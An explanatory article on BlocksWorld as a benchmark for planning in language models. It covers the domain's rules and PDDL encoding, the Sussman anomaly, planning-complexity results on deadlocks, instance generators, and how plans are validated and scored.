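# BlocksWorld as a test of planning in language models

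## BlocksWorld and the terms of planning

BlocksWorld is a planning problem about stacks of blocks on a table. The solver must find a sequence of actions that turns one arrangement into another, using a hand that can hold one block at a time. The rules fit on half a page, and a computer can generate as many new problems as needed and check every answer. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that the problem has little direct practical significance, yet no other example has appeared so often in AI planning research since the 1960s. Since 2022, researchers have also used it to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

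### The blocks and the four actions

The blocks differ only in name, usually a letter or a colour. Each block sits on the table or on exactly one other block, and has at most one block directly on top of it. The table never fills up, so the hand can always put a block down there, and a block's position on the table doesn't matter.

Five kinds of fact are enough to describe any situation: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear, the hand is holding a block, or the hand is empty. A block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. Four actions change these facts. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can perform the action, and effects, which are the facts the action makes true or false.

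| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
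| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty |

Pick-up lifts a block off the table, and unstack lifts one off another block. Putting a block down reverses picking it up, and stacking reverses unstacking. Because every action can be undone, a bad move can make a plan longer but can never make the goal unreachable.

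*PDDL Generators*, a collection of programs by Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann that produce planning problems, includes a version of BlocksWorld without a hand. It has three actions, which move a block from the table to another block, from a block to the table, or from one block to another. Each of these corresponds to two of the actions listed in the table above, so a plan's length is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. Most work on language models uses the four-action version.

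### States, goals and plans

Planning researchers write such rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In PDDL the pick-up action looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?b))
               (not (clear ?b)) (holding ?b)))
```

The question mark in `?b` indicates a variable. Replacing `?b` with block A gives the action of picking up A, and the same definition works for any number of blocks. The effects list only the facts that change, and all other facts stay the same.

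A domain is the set of rules that a family of problems shares. In BlocksWorld, it consists of the five kinds of fact and the four actions. An instance is one problem in that family, made up of a list of blocks, an initial state and a goal. A state is the complete list of facts true at one moment, and any fact missing from the list is false.

A goal usually specifies less than a full state. Seipp and colleagues' generator creates two random arrangements and turns the second into a goal by keeping only the facts about which block is on which. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four coloured blocks. Red starts on blue, yellow starts on orange, and the only goal is to have orange on red. The hand can unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. Red can stay on blue, and yellow can end up anywhere that is not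 in the way. Many final states satisfy this goal, so a plan can be correct without matching a reference answer.

With these terms the idea of a correct plan becomes exact. Write a state as a set of facts *s*, and let each action *a* have a set of preconditions, a set of facts it adds and a set of facts it deletes. The hand may take the action when all its preconditions are in *s*, and the next state is

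*s′* = (*s* − delete(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is permitted when the hand takes it and the final state contains every fact in the goal. Executing a plan step by step is enough to check it, and a program that does this is called a validator. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest total cost, which means a shortest one if every action costs the same. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan. The difference matters in BlocksWorld because a valid plan is always easy to find, while a shortest one can be very hard to find.

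A classical planner is a program that reads a domain and an instance in PDDL and searches for a plan. In *The Role of Logic in Planning*, Bacchus (2000) describes a classical planning problem as one with a fixed and known initial state and a goal made up of facts that must all hold at the end. In BlocksWorld, every action also has exactly the effects in its description. The hand never drops a block, and nobody else touches the table. Bacchus points out that such problems are only some of those that AI applications need to solve. A good BlocksWorld score therefore doesn't show how well a system would handle hidden information or unexpected events.

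### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known BlocksWorld instance has only three blocks. C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions solve it:

| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
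| 4 | Stack B on C | A on the table, B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists. A has to end up on B and B on C, so both must move. C must move too, because the hand cannot lift A while C is on top of it. Each of the three blocks needs at least one lift and one release, which makes six actions.

The instance became famous because it defeats the obvious strategy of finishing one part of the goal, or subgoal, before turning to the other. Suppose a planner tries to get A onto B first. It unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. Now B has to go onto C, but B is underneath A. The planner must take A off, which undoes the subgoal it has just completed, then move B onto C and put A back. The result is a valid plan of ten actions.

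Starting with the subgoal of putting B on C is worse. Two actions achieve it, but they leave A at the bottom of a stack of three. To get A onto B, the planner has to take B off C, take C off A, and then stack A on B. B is then no longer on C and has A on top of it, so the planner must undo that too. If it keeps working on one subgoal at a time, it needs fourteen actions in all.

The optimal six-action plan works because it interleaves the two subgoals. It takes C off A to prepare for putting A on B, but puts B on C before moving A, so it never undoes anything it has achieved. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) gives the usual description of the anomaly, that reaching one subgoal means destroying another and restoring it later, but this applies only to a planner that takes the subgoals one by one.

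The anomaly is named after Gerald Sussman, who worked on it as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes HACKER, a program that wrote and debugged small programs for moving blocks. Given a new problem, HACKER searched its library of procedures it had already worked out, and if none fitted, it wrote one from more general knowledge. Its design therefore made explicit the difference between retrieving an answer and constructing one, whereas nobody can simply inspect a language model to see which it has done.

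### From SHRDLU to the planning competitions

Seipp and colleagues trace BlocksWorld back to Terry Winograd's doctoral work at MIT. That work produced SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations in English about a simulated box of toy blocks and pyramids. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, describes a program with the knowledge a simple robot would need if it had only a hand and an eye. A user could tell it to move objects, ask about the scene, and ask about its plans and actions. Winograd was studying language, and he used blocks to give the program a subject small enough to understand completely.

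PDDL's way of writing actions comes from robotics research at about the same time. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) presented a problem-solving program for a robot that moves around rooms and pushes boxes. They wanted to avoid the frame problem, which arose in an earlier system by Cordell Green that treated planning as proving a theorem. The programmer had to add a statement for everything that an action left unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. The system might then have to prove after every step that a given box had not moved. Nilsson and Fikes instead gave each action a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and assumed that everything else remained true. With this method, picking up a block from the table changes four facts, however many blocks the instance contains.

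Drew McDermott and colleagues developed PDDL in 1998 so that different planners could compete on the same problems. BlocksWorld was not among the six domains of that first competition. It was one of five domains in the second, in 2000, and the organisers made the instances harder by adding blocks, according to the WITAS Project's *TALPlanner Wins First Prize at AIPS Planning Competition*. Fifteen teams took part, and their programs had up to 30 minutes of computing time per problem, according to the competition page of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS).

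Bacchus, who organised the 2000 competition, was struck by how the prize-winning planners worked. They began at the initial state, computed the complete state that each permitted action would produce, and repeated this from the new states until they reached one that satisfied the goal. In the Sussman instance, such a planner can start by unstacking C or picking up B. If it unstacks C, it can then put C on the table, stack it on B, or return it to A. The options multiply quickly, and for most of the field's history researchers had dismissed this forward search as impractical. The winners had found good ways of deciding which states to pursue. FF (Fast Forward), the winner among the fully automatic planners, roughly estimated how far each state was from the goal. TALPlanner, which won the track for planners with extra advice, used hand-written rules for each domain to discard unpromising sequences.

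By 1997, some planning researchers thought the field should have stopped using BlocksWorld. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote that year that they risked "being branded cranks" for their long attachment to the domain. They argued that researchers have to find out why planning is difficult, not just complain that it is, and that an artificial domain allows both theorems and controlled experiments.

### Planning or recall

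The case for controlled experiments grew stronger when people began asking language models for plans. A model trained on much of the web can produce a sensible recipe or wedding schedule, but it may not have worked anything out, since the web contains thousands of both. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, divide planning into two jobs. The first is to discover which actions are available and what they do, which takes broad knowledge. The second is to choose among those actions and order them so that no step spoils another. They argue that most reported cases of planning by language models involved only the first job, either because the ordering was trivial or because the standard of correctness was very forgiving.

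Human judges made this worse, because readers tend to give a plausible-sounding plan for tidying a kitchen the benefit of the doubt, even if no robot could execute it. A person who points out mistakes and asks the model to try again may be doing the planning. Valmeekam and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

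BlocksWorld tests planning without requiring the model to discover which moves are allowed. In the 2022 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues, then at Arizona State University, put all the rules into the prompt in plain English, followed by a solved example and a new instance. The model only had to find a workable order of moves, and a program could check whether it had. The group contrasted this with the reasoning tests then in use, such as school mathematics problems and yes-or-no questions about everyday life, which they considered too shallow to support the claims people were making about language models.

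Other researchers adopted the test, and it is still in use. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to correct their own mistakes, uses 9,132 BlocksWorld problems with 3 to 12 blocks. The solutions came from FF, the planner that won the 2000 planning competition.

BlocksWorld separates planning from recall less cleanly than the 2022 paper suggests. The paper argued that describing the domain in the prompt forces a model to go beyond repeating its training data. But the rules it described are the standard ones, and BlocksWorld has been a stock example for half a century. The Sussman anomaly appears in textbooks and encyclopaedias, and collections of solved instances are on the web. Even when a randomly generated instance is new to a model, the training data may include many examples of the method for solving it.

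Changing the words in a problem can make recall harder. The 1998 competition had already done this. *AIPS Competitions*, a summary of the first two contests, describes a "mystery" domain by McDermott, which was a package-delivery problem with meaningless names for its objects and actions. The names make no difference to a classical planner, because it uses only the structure of preconditions and effects. Valmeekam and colleagues did the same to BlocksWorld, and GPT-4, which had solved about a third of the ordinary instances, failed on nearly all of the renamed ones.

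## How difficulty is set

Renaming the blocks and actions doesn't change how hard the underlying problem is. To make it harder, testers usually add blocks, which rapidly increases the number of possible arrangements. But that increase is a poor guide to difficulty, because a solver can find a valid plan while ignoring nearly all of those arrangements, and the difficulty of finding a shortest plan depends on how the blocks obstruct one another.

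### Counting the states

Suppose that the hand is empty and the *n* blocks form exactly *k* stacks. One way to produce such a state is to write the blocks in a row and cut the row into *k* pieces, each of which becomes a stack. The row has *n*! possible orders. The *k* − 1 cuts can go in any of the *n* − 1 gaps between blocks, which gives C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) possibilities, the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 gaps from *n* − 1. This procedure produces every state *k*! times over, because the order of the stacks on the table makes no difference. Dividing by *k*! and adding up the results for every possible number of stacks gives the total:

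*a*(*n*) = Σ C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) · *n*!/*k*!, with *k* running from 1 to *n*.

For three blocks, the sum is six single towers, six states with two stacks, and one state with every block on the table, for a total of 13. An exercise from the University of Texas at Austin, in which students write a program to generate these arrangements, lists all 13 as a check.

The hand may also be holding a block. There are *n* choices for that block, and the remaining *n* − 1 can form any of *a*(*n* − 1) arrangements, so this adds *n* · *a*(*n* − 1) states.

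| Blocks | Hand empty | Hand holding a block | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| 5 | 501 | 365 | 866 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 45,965,530 | 104,906,621 |

Twenty blocks can be arranged in about 6 × 10²⁰ ways. But few actions are possible at any moment, because an empty hand can lift only the top block of a stack and so has one possible action per stack. For ten blocks, the formula above gives an average of almost exactly three stacks, and therefore three actions. *Exploring the Blocks World state space* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2022) presents exact methods for computing such averages.

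### Finding any plan

The main results on plan length come from *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992). The paper uses a version of BlocksWorld without a hand, so each move counts as two of the four standard actions.

A simple method for solving BlocksWorld problems is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so a problem with *m* blocks takes at most 2*m* moves. Ten blocks take at most 20 moves, or 40 actions, even though there are more than a hundred million states. The method works without comparing alternatives or backtracking.

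Gupta and Nau also gave a less wasteful method. Call a block "in place" if its position agrees with the goal and so does the position of every block beneath it. A block that sits on the right neighbour is not in place if the neighbour itself has to move. The method repeats the following steps until the goal holds:

1. If some clear block can go directly onto the block where the goal puts it, and that lower block is in place, move it there.
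2. If not, look for a clear block that is out of place and that the goal does not put on top of any other block. Move it to the table, where it can stay.
3. If there is no such block either, take any clear block that is out of place off its stack and put it on the table for the time being.

This is a form of hill-climbing, meaning that the program takes any step that brings it closer to the goal and doesn't look further ahead. Blocks that start in place never move. Every other block moves once if it can go straight to its final position, and twice if it has to be put on the table first. If *q* blocks are in place at the start, every plan needs at least *m* − *q* moves, and this method uses at most 2(*m* − *q*), so its plans are never more than twice the optimal length.

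The only waste comes from the temporary stops on the table. Gupta and Nau proved that the length of an optimal plan is

*m* − *q* + *r*,

where *r* is the smallest number of temporary stops with which the method can finish. The first two terms are easy to compute, since a program can simply count the blocks that are out of place. All the difficulty of finding a shortest plan is in *r*.

### Deadlocks

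A small example shows where *r* comes from. A is on B, and C is on D. The goal is to have A on D and C on B. B and D are already in place, but A can't go onto D because C is there, and C can't go onto B because A is there. One of them has to wait on the table. There are four blocks, two of them in place, and one temporary stop, so the formula gives 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 moves. In the four-action version, an optimal plan is:

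1. Unstack A from B.
2. Put down A.
3. Unstack C from D.
4. Stack C on B.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on D.

Gupta and Nau call such a situation a deadlock. In general, a set of misplaced blocks is deadlocked if the blocks can be arranged in a circle so that each has to end up above some block that the next one is currently above. The circle can be as small as a single block. Suppose that A is on B, C is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A has to come off B so that B can move onto C, and then go back on B. A is therefore deadlocked by itself, and the formula gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 moves.

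The Sussman anomaly also takes three moves, but it contains no deadlock. The hill-climbing method solves it without putting any block in a temporary position, because C can stay on the table. By contrast, in the example with A and C in each other's way, a planner can pursue the two subgoals in either order without undoing anything. Researchers had valued BlocksWorld mainly as a source of problems like Sussman's. Gupta and Nau showed that such conflicts between subgoals are easy to handle and that the real obstacle to optimal planning is deadlock, which had attracted much less attention.

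A single deadlock is cheap to resolve, since one extra move is enough. Trouble starts when several deadlocks share blocks. Gupta and Nau give an example with 13 blocks, listed here from top to bottom:

| | Stack 1 | Stack 2 | Stack 3 | Stack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | D, E, F | G, H, I | J, K, L, M |
| Goal | A, K, B | D, L, E | G, M, H | J, C, F, I |

There are six deadlocks. A, D and G each block their own move to their final position, and J forms a further deadlock with each of them. Moving J to the table is a mistake, even though it breaks three deadlocks at once and moving A, D or G breaks only two. A, D and G have to go to the table anyway, and moving them there also breaks every deadlock involving J. The shortest plan therefore leaves J alone until it can go directly to its final position. Of the 13 blocks, only I starts in place, and A, D and G each need an extra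 move, so this plan has 13 − 1 + 3 = 15 moves. Any plan that puts J on the table has at least 16.

No known method always finds the best set of blocks to move in a large group of interlocking deadlocks without risking an enormous amount of computation. Gupta and Nau proved that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof starts from one of those problems, feedback arc set, where the task is to remove all loops from a diagram of points joined by arrows by deleting as few arrows as possible.

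They convert any such diagram into a BlocksWorld instance. Each arrow becomes a block, and each loop of arrows becomes a deadlock among the corresponding blocks. Putting a block on the table has the same effect as deleting its arrow. A diagram with *p* points produces *p* stacks of 2*p* + 3 blocks, and every block except the *p* at the bottom has to move. The shortest plan therefore has 2*p*² + 2*p* moves, plus one for each arrow in the smallest set that breaks every loop. Anyone who could find the shortest plan quickly could also solve the original problem quickly.

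Finding a shortest plan is as hard when the goal fixes the position of every block as it is in the general case, because Gupta and Nau's method can fill in the missing parts of any achievable goal so that every shortest plan for the completed goal is also a shortest plan for the original one. They had informally asked several prominent planning researchers about fully specified goals, and some thought the problem was obviously easy while others thought it was obviously hard.

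### How hard typical instances are

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst cases, which Gupta and Nau constructed deliberately. Slaney and Thiébaux studied random instances. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* (1996), they showed that several near-optimal methods need only time proportional to the number of blocks, whereas Gupta and Nau's bound on computing time grew with the cube of the problem's size. Slaney and Thiébaux's programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second, and the plans were much better than the guarantee of twice the optimum suggests. They conjectured from these results that, as instances grow, even the simplest linear-time method might do as well on average as an optimal one.

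The simplest method puts every block on the table first. Slaney and Thiébaux found that, for instances with up to about 100 blocks, its plans average roughly 1.22 times the optimal length. A language model whose plans for random instances are a fifth longer than necessary has therefore done about as well as a procedure with no lookahead.

Finding optimal plans is often feasible too. BWOPT, a program that does this, works well with up to about 150 blocks. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote it specifically for BlocksWorld, so it can exploit the domain's structure, which a general planner has to discover.

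Problems with the same number of blocks can differ greatly in difficulty. While evaluating a new planner in 2001, Jose-Luis Ambite also ran an older general-purpose planner called IPP on 25 random 20-block problems from the same generator. IPP solved 11 of them in under 100 seconds and had not solved the other 14 by the 1,000-second limit.

Slaney and Thiébaux studied the distribution of easy and hard instances in *Blocks World Revisited* (2001). Gupta and Nau's analysis implies that some instances can't be hard. If every block starts on the table, no block is above another, so there can't be any deadlocks. If all the blocks start in a single tower, there may be many deadlocks, but there is never a choice about which block to set aside, because only the top block is accessible. The choice can be difficult only if at least two towers have two or more blocks each, the deadlocks overlap, and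 the tester requires the shortest plan.

### The settings a tester can change

These results make it possible to separate several settings that the single word "difficulty" tends to run together.

| Setting | What happens when the tester raises it |
|---|---|
| Number of blocks | The state has more facts, and the number of possible states explodes. The plan may stay the same length. |
| Plan length | The solver has to get more actions right in a row. |
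| Tower height | The hand has to remove more blocks to reach a buried one, at two actions per block. |
| Number of towers | The solver has more places to look for a block and more possible moves. |
| Number of goals | More blocks have a required position, so the solver has more subgoals to put in order. |
| Deadlocks | More blocks may have to move twice. If deadlocks overlap, it matters which blocks move first to the table. |
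| Optimal plan required | The solver has to choose the right blocks to set aside, where otherwise any choice would do. |

The settings interact, but none of them fixes the others. The problems in *Search, Fail, Recover* have at most 12 blocks, for instance, and need as few as 3 actions or as many as 42. Four instances with 20 blocks show how far apart the settings can be:

| Start | Goal | Shortest plan | Temporary stops |
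|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks on the table | One named block on another | 1 move | 0 |
| All blocks on the table | A single tower | 19 moves | 0 |
| A single tower | The same tower upside down | 20 moves | 0 |
| A single tower | The bottom block on top, the rest in the same order | 38 moves | 18 |

None of these instances requires a difficult choice. In the last one, the solver has to take the whole tower apart and rebuild almost all of it, and 18 blocks obstruct their own final placement, so they have to be set aside first. Although this takes many moves, only one block can usefully move at each step. Gupta and Nau's 13-block example has a much shorter solution but is harder to solve optimally, because a solver that starts with the block that looks most promising misses the shortest solution.

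The longer plans do require record-keeping. To write the next action correctly, the solver must know which block is on top of each stack and whether the hand is empty, and every action changes those facts. Suppose a solver knows the right method but has an independent 1% chance of getting each action wrong and never corrects a mistake. It will complete the 19-move plan, which has 38 actions, about 68% of the time, and the 38-move plan, which has 76, about 47% of the time. Its scores would fall as problems grow, even though it never had to search.

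Bonet and Geffner (2023) make the difference between size and search more exact in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*. They analyse a search that explores outwards from the initial state and abandons any state that doesn't make at least one fact true for the first time. If a problem has "width" 1, this pruning still leaves a shortest plan to be found. At width 2, the search must also keep states in which some pair of facts is true together for the first time, and higher widths extend this to larger combinations.

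Clearing a particular block has a width of at most 1, and putting one particular block on another has a width of at most 2, however many blocks there are. An instance with *n* blocks has (*n* + 1)² possible facts, or 121 with ten blocks. To find a shortest plan in the ten-block case, the search needs to explore at most 121 of the 105 million states to clear a block, and at most 121², or 14,641, to put one block on another. Bonet and Geffner show that no fixed width is enough for BlocksWorld as a whole, where the number of goals is unlimited.

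A tester can add blocks to enlarge the state space as much as desired and keep the search fairly easy if the goal concerns only one or two blocks. Extra blocks that play no part in the solution still make the problem harder for a language model, because they lengthen the description and obscure the relevant facts. But a failure on such an instance suggests a problem with reading or tracking the state, and is weak evidence about the model's ability to weigh alternative plans.

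### How the generator changes the test

Testers rarely adjust all these settings by hand. A program called a generator produces the instances, and its design determines most of the settings.

The standard choice is BWSTATES, a program by Slaney and Thiébaux that draws every possible state with equal probability. A program that places blocks one at a time, each on the table or on an existing stack, can never put a later block underneath an earlier one, so it misses many states. The method in *Blocks World Revisited* instead starts with each block as a separate, unattached tower. It then joins towers to one another or puts them on the table, using counts of the possible states to set the probability of each choice. The programmer ztangent published a one-page version in *Random Blocksworld State Generator*.

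When every state is equally likely, a few tall towers are more likely than many short ones, because there are more ways to order the blocks in them. Among the 4,051 hand-empty states with six blocks, 1,800 have two towers and only one has six. The average number of towers grows roughly with the square root of the number of blocks, so a random state with 100 blocks has around ten towers of around ten blocks. A tester who uses BWSTATES and adds blocks therefore makes the towers both taller and more numerous.

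*Planning with Transformers* (2026) first draws the number of stacks in the initial state, from one up to the number of blocks, and always uses a single tower as the goal. If every number of stacks is equally likely, a six-block instance has a one in six chance of starting with all its blocks on the table, compared with one in 4,051 under BWSTATES. These flat states contain no deadlocks, so the two generators produce noticeably different tests even with the same number of blocks.

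The PDDL generator that Seipp and colleagues distribute draws its initial and goal arrangements from BWSTATES. Its only settings are the number of blocks, the choice between three and four actions, and a random seed. The number of blocks is limited to 200 unless the user changes the code. Tower heights, plan lengths and deadlocks are left to chance. Very small instances can be trivial, because the goal lists only which block is on which. If the goal arrangement has every block on the table, the goal is empty and an empty plan solves the problem. With three blocks, this happens in one draw out of 13.

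PDDL can describe the rules of a domain but not which instances a tester wants. In *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) complain that this choice has usually been hidden in a generator's code. Researchers who wanted to make a precise claim about a domain had to fall back on phrases such as "the set of instances that can be generated by generator X". Müller and colleagues distinguish restrictions that keep an instance legal, such as the rule that no block may be on top of itself, from restrictions that select the legal instances the tester wants.

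Their system takes both kinds of restriction as input and prompts a language model to write a suitable generator in Python. It then runs the generator, checks the instances and sends any errors back to the model to fix. One of their examples specifies instances in which all the blocks start on the table and must end up in a single tower. Gupta and Nau's formula shows how much easier that restriction makes the problem. The bottom block is already in place and there are no deadlocks, so *n* blocks always take *n* − 1 moves, or 2(*n* − 1) actions, and the solver only has to stack the blocks in the order the goal gives, from the bottom up.

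Testers sometimes want this kind of regularity because it lets them find the optimal plan length without running a planner. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues never put two goal blocks in the same tower. This rules out deadlocks and gives a simple formula for the optimal length in most of their instances.

The table can also differ between versions of BlocksWorld. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple used a version with only three positions for stacks. The blocks start in two stacks in alphabetical order, with the third position empty, and the goal is a single stack that alternates between blocks from the two starting stacks. With four blocks, B starts on A and D starts on C, and the goal from the bottom up is D, B, C, A. On an ordinary table, this is about as easy as an instance can be. The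 solver puts D on the table, then stacks B, C and A on it in that order, and each block is clear when it needs to move. The same pattern solves larger instances, with one move per block and no deadlocks.

But the Apple version also requires the finished stack to stand in the first position, where A and B start. The solver has to move both blocks before putting D there, and the shortest plan grows from four moves to seven. The general guarantee of two moves per block no longer applies, because it depends on the table always having room. Gupta and Nau found that a valid plan is still easy to construct when the table has at least three positions, though their bound on its length grows somewhat faster than the number of blocks. If the blocks also differ in size and none may rest on a smaller one, three positions are enough to reproduce the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which each additional disc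 roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

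## How plans and intermediate states are checked

Checking a BlocksWorld plan is easy even when finding a good one is hard. The checking program doesn't have to search or compare alternatives. It only has to follow the plan:

1. Set the current state to the initial state.
2. Look up the preconditions of the next action. If any of them is missing from the current state, stop and reject the plan.
3. Otherwise, remove the facts that the action deletes, add the facts that it adds, and return to step 2.
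4. When no actions are left, accept the plan if the current state contains every fact in the goal, and reject it if not.

In the four-action version, each action has at most three preconditions and changes at most five facts, regardless of the number of blocks. Apart from reading the initial state and the goal, the work of checking a plan therefore grows in proportion to the plan's length. For example, checking the 76-action plan that moves the bottom block of a 20-block tower to the top takes at most 228 precondition tests and 380 fact updates.

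Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* that checking a plan in any classical planning domain takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This remains true when the rules contain variables, as they do in PDDL, because the program only has to match the names in each action to the variables in its definition.

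### A faulty plan

Suppose a model tries to solve the Sussman anomaly, in which C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. It proposes to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, and then pick up B.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | All true | A and B on the table; A and B clear; hand holding C |
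| 2 | Put down C | All true | A, B and C on the table; all three clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | All true | B and C on the table; B and C clear; hand holding A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | All true | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up B | B is on the table and the hand is empty, but B is not clear | None: the program rejects the plan |

A checker needs to test preconditions because an illegal plan can still seem to reach the goal. Suppose the plan had a sixth action, stack B on C, and the checker applied each action's effects without testing its preconditions. Step 5 would put B in the hand with A still on top of it. Step 6 would put B on C, so the final state would contain both A on B and B on C. The plan would appear to reach the goal in six actions, as many as the shortest valid plan, but only because the hand lifted two blocks at once.

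### What VAL reports

The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first developed for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. They also wanted it to settle what PDDL means, since few people read a formal definition closely and a proof that a planner is correct depends on its author's interpretation of the rules. A shared validator checks every plan against the same interpretation. VAL can also handle actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, such as a spacecraft's battery charge, but BlocksWorld needs neither.

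By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed setting lists the actions that failed, and another gives advice on which facts would have to change. For the faulty plan above, the advice would be to make "B is clear" true, and it would omit the two preconditions that already hold. The advice does not include which action would clear B or where in the plan to put it. Howey and colleagues point out that working this out is, in the worst case, as hard as planning.

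To count errors after the first one, a tester must decide whether an illegal action still takes effect. In the six-action version of the faulty plan, if the program applies the effects of picking up B, the preconditions of step 6 are met and the plan has one error. If the program skips the illegal action, the hand is empty at step 6 and the plan has two errors. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, print a sample error list that seems to follow the first convention. At step 7, the plan picks up a red block that is not clear. At step 8, it stacks the red block, and the only unmet precondition listed is that the block underneath should be clear, so the program must have treated the red block as being in the hand.

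The first error doesn't depend on this choice, so it is safer to compare across models. VAL's verdict can also serve as a training reward, as in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026).

### Scores beyond pass and fail

The usual score is the share of plans that are valid, which gives a plan with one mistake at the end no more credit than a string of random actions. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) criticises the score for this and proposes measures of how close a failed plan is to a valid one.

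A simpler remedy is to record why each plan failed. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, sort failures on solvable problems into four kinds when a model submits a complete plan. Either the program can't read the output, an action's preconditions don't hold, every action is legal but the goal isn't reached, or the model wrongly answers that no plan exists. They also score valid plans for economy, by dividing the length of the shortest plan by the length of the plan submitted. Applied to the Sussman anomaly, these measures give:

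| | Six-action plan | Valid ten-action plan | Faulty five-action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Yes | No |
| First error | None | None | Step 5: B is not clear |
| Goals met in the last legal state | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Economy | 1 | 0.6 | 0, because the plan is invalid |

The number of goals met is a poor measure of progress because it can rise when a move leaves the model further from finishing. After step 2 of the faulty plan, all three blocks are on the table, no goal holds, and four more actions would finish the job. After step 4, A is on B, so one of the two goals holds, but finishing now takes six more actions, as many as at the start.

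If the model also writes down the state after each action, a program can compare each written state with the true one. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes a step-by-step simulation that finds where a model's written working first becomes wrong. This can distinguish between mistakes that look identical in the plan. For example, if the model that produced the faulty plan wrote after step 4 that B was clear, its record of the blocks was wrong, and picking up B was consistent with that record. If it wrote that A was on B and B was not clear, its record was correct, but it still broke the rule.

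The percentage of correct facts can overstate how well a model tracks the state, since most facts stay the same from one step to the next. With 20 blocks in four stacks and an empty hand, a state contains 25 facts: a position for each block, a clear block on each stack, and the empty hand. Lifting a block makes three of them false, so a model that copied the old state would still have 22 of its 25 facts right. Checking whether the whole state is correct is stricter and more informative.

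### Proving that a plan is optimal

Anyone can check that a plan is valid by executing it, but the plan usually contains no evidence that a shorter one doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues prove that checking whether a given plan is optimal is coNP-complete for classical planning in general. Roughly, producing a shorter plan is enough to show that a plan is not optimal, but nobody knows of equally compact evidence that would always show that a plan is optimal. Gupta and Nau showed that finding an optimal plan in BlocksWorld is NP-hard.

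A plan is easy to confirm as the shortest possible if it moves each misplaced block exactly once and leaves the others alone. If a plan moves some block twice, the tester has to determine whether different moves could have avoided the second one.

To check whether a plan is as short as possible, researchers usually run a classical planner that guarantees optimal plans and compare the lengths. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* does this with Fast Downward, a widely used planning system. The comparison is only as reliable as the planner, and it can't be made if the planner runs out of time or memory.

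Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, remove the need to trust the planner. Their planner outputs a plan together with a certificate of optimality. VAL checks the plan and calculates its cost, and a separate program checks the certificate. The certificate describes a collection of pairs, each consisting of a state and a cost of reaching it, and proves three things about the collection:

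- It contains the initial state at cost 0.
- Any permitted action leads from a pair in the collection to another pair in the collection, once the action's cost has been added.
- It contains no goal state at a lower cost than the plan's.

A cheaper plan would have to begin inside the collection and end outside it, and the second property makes that impossible.

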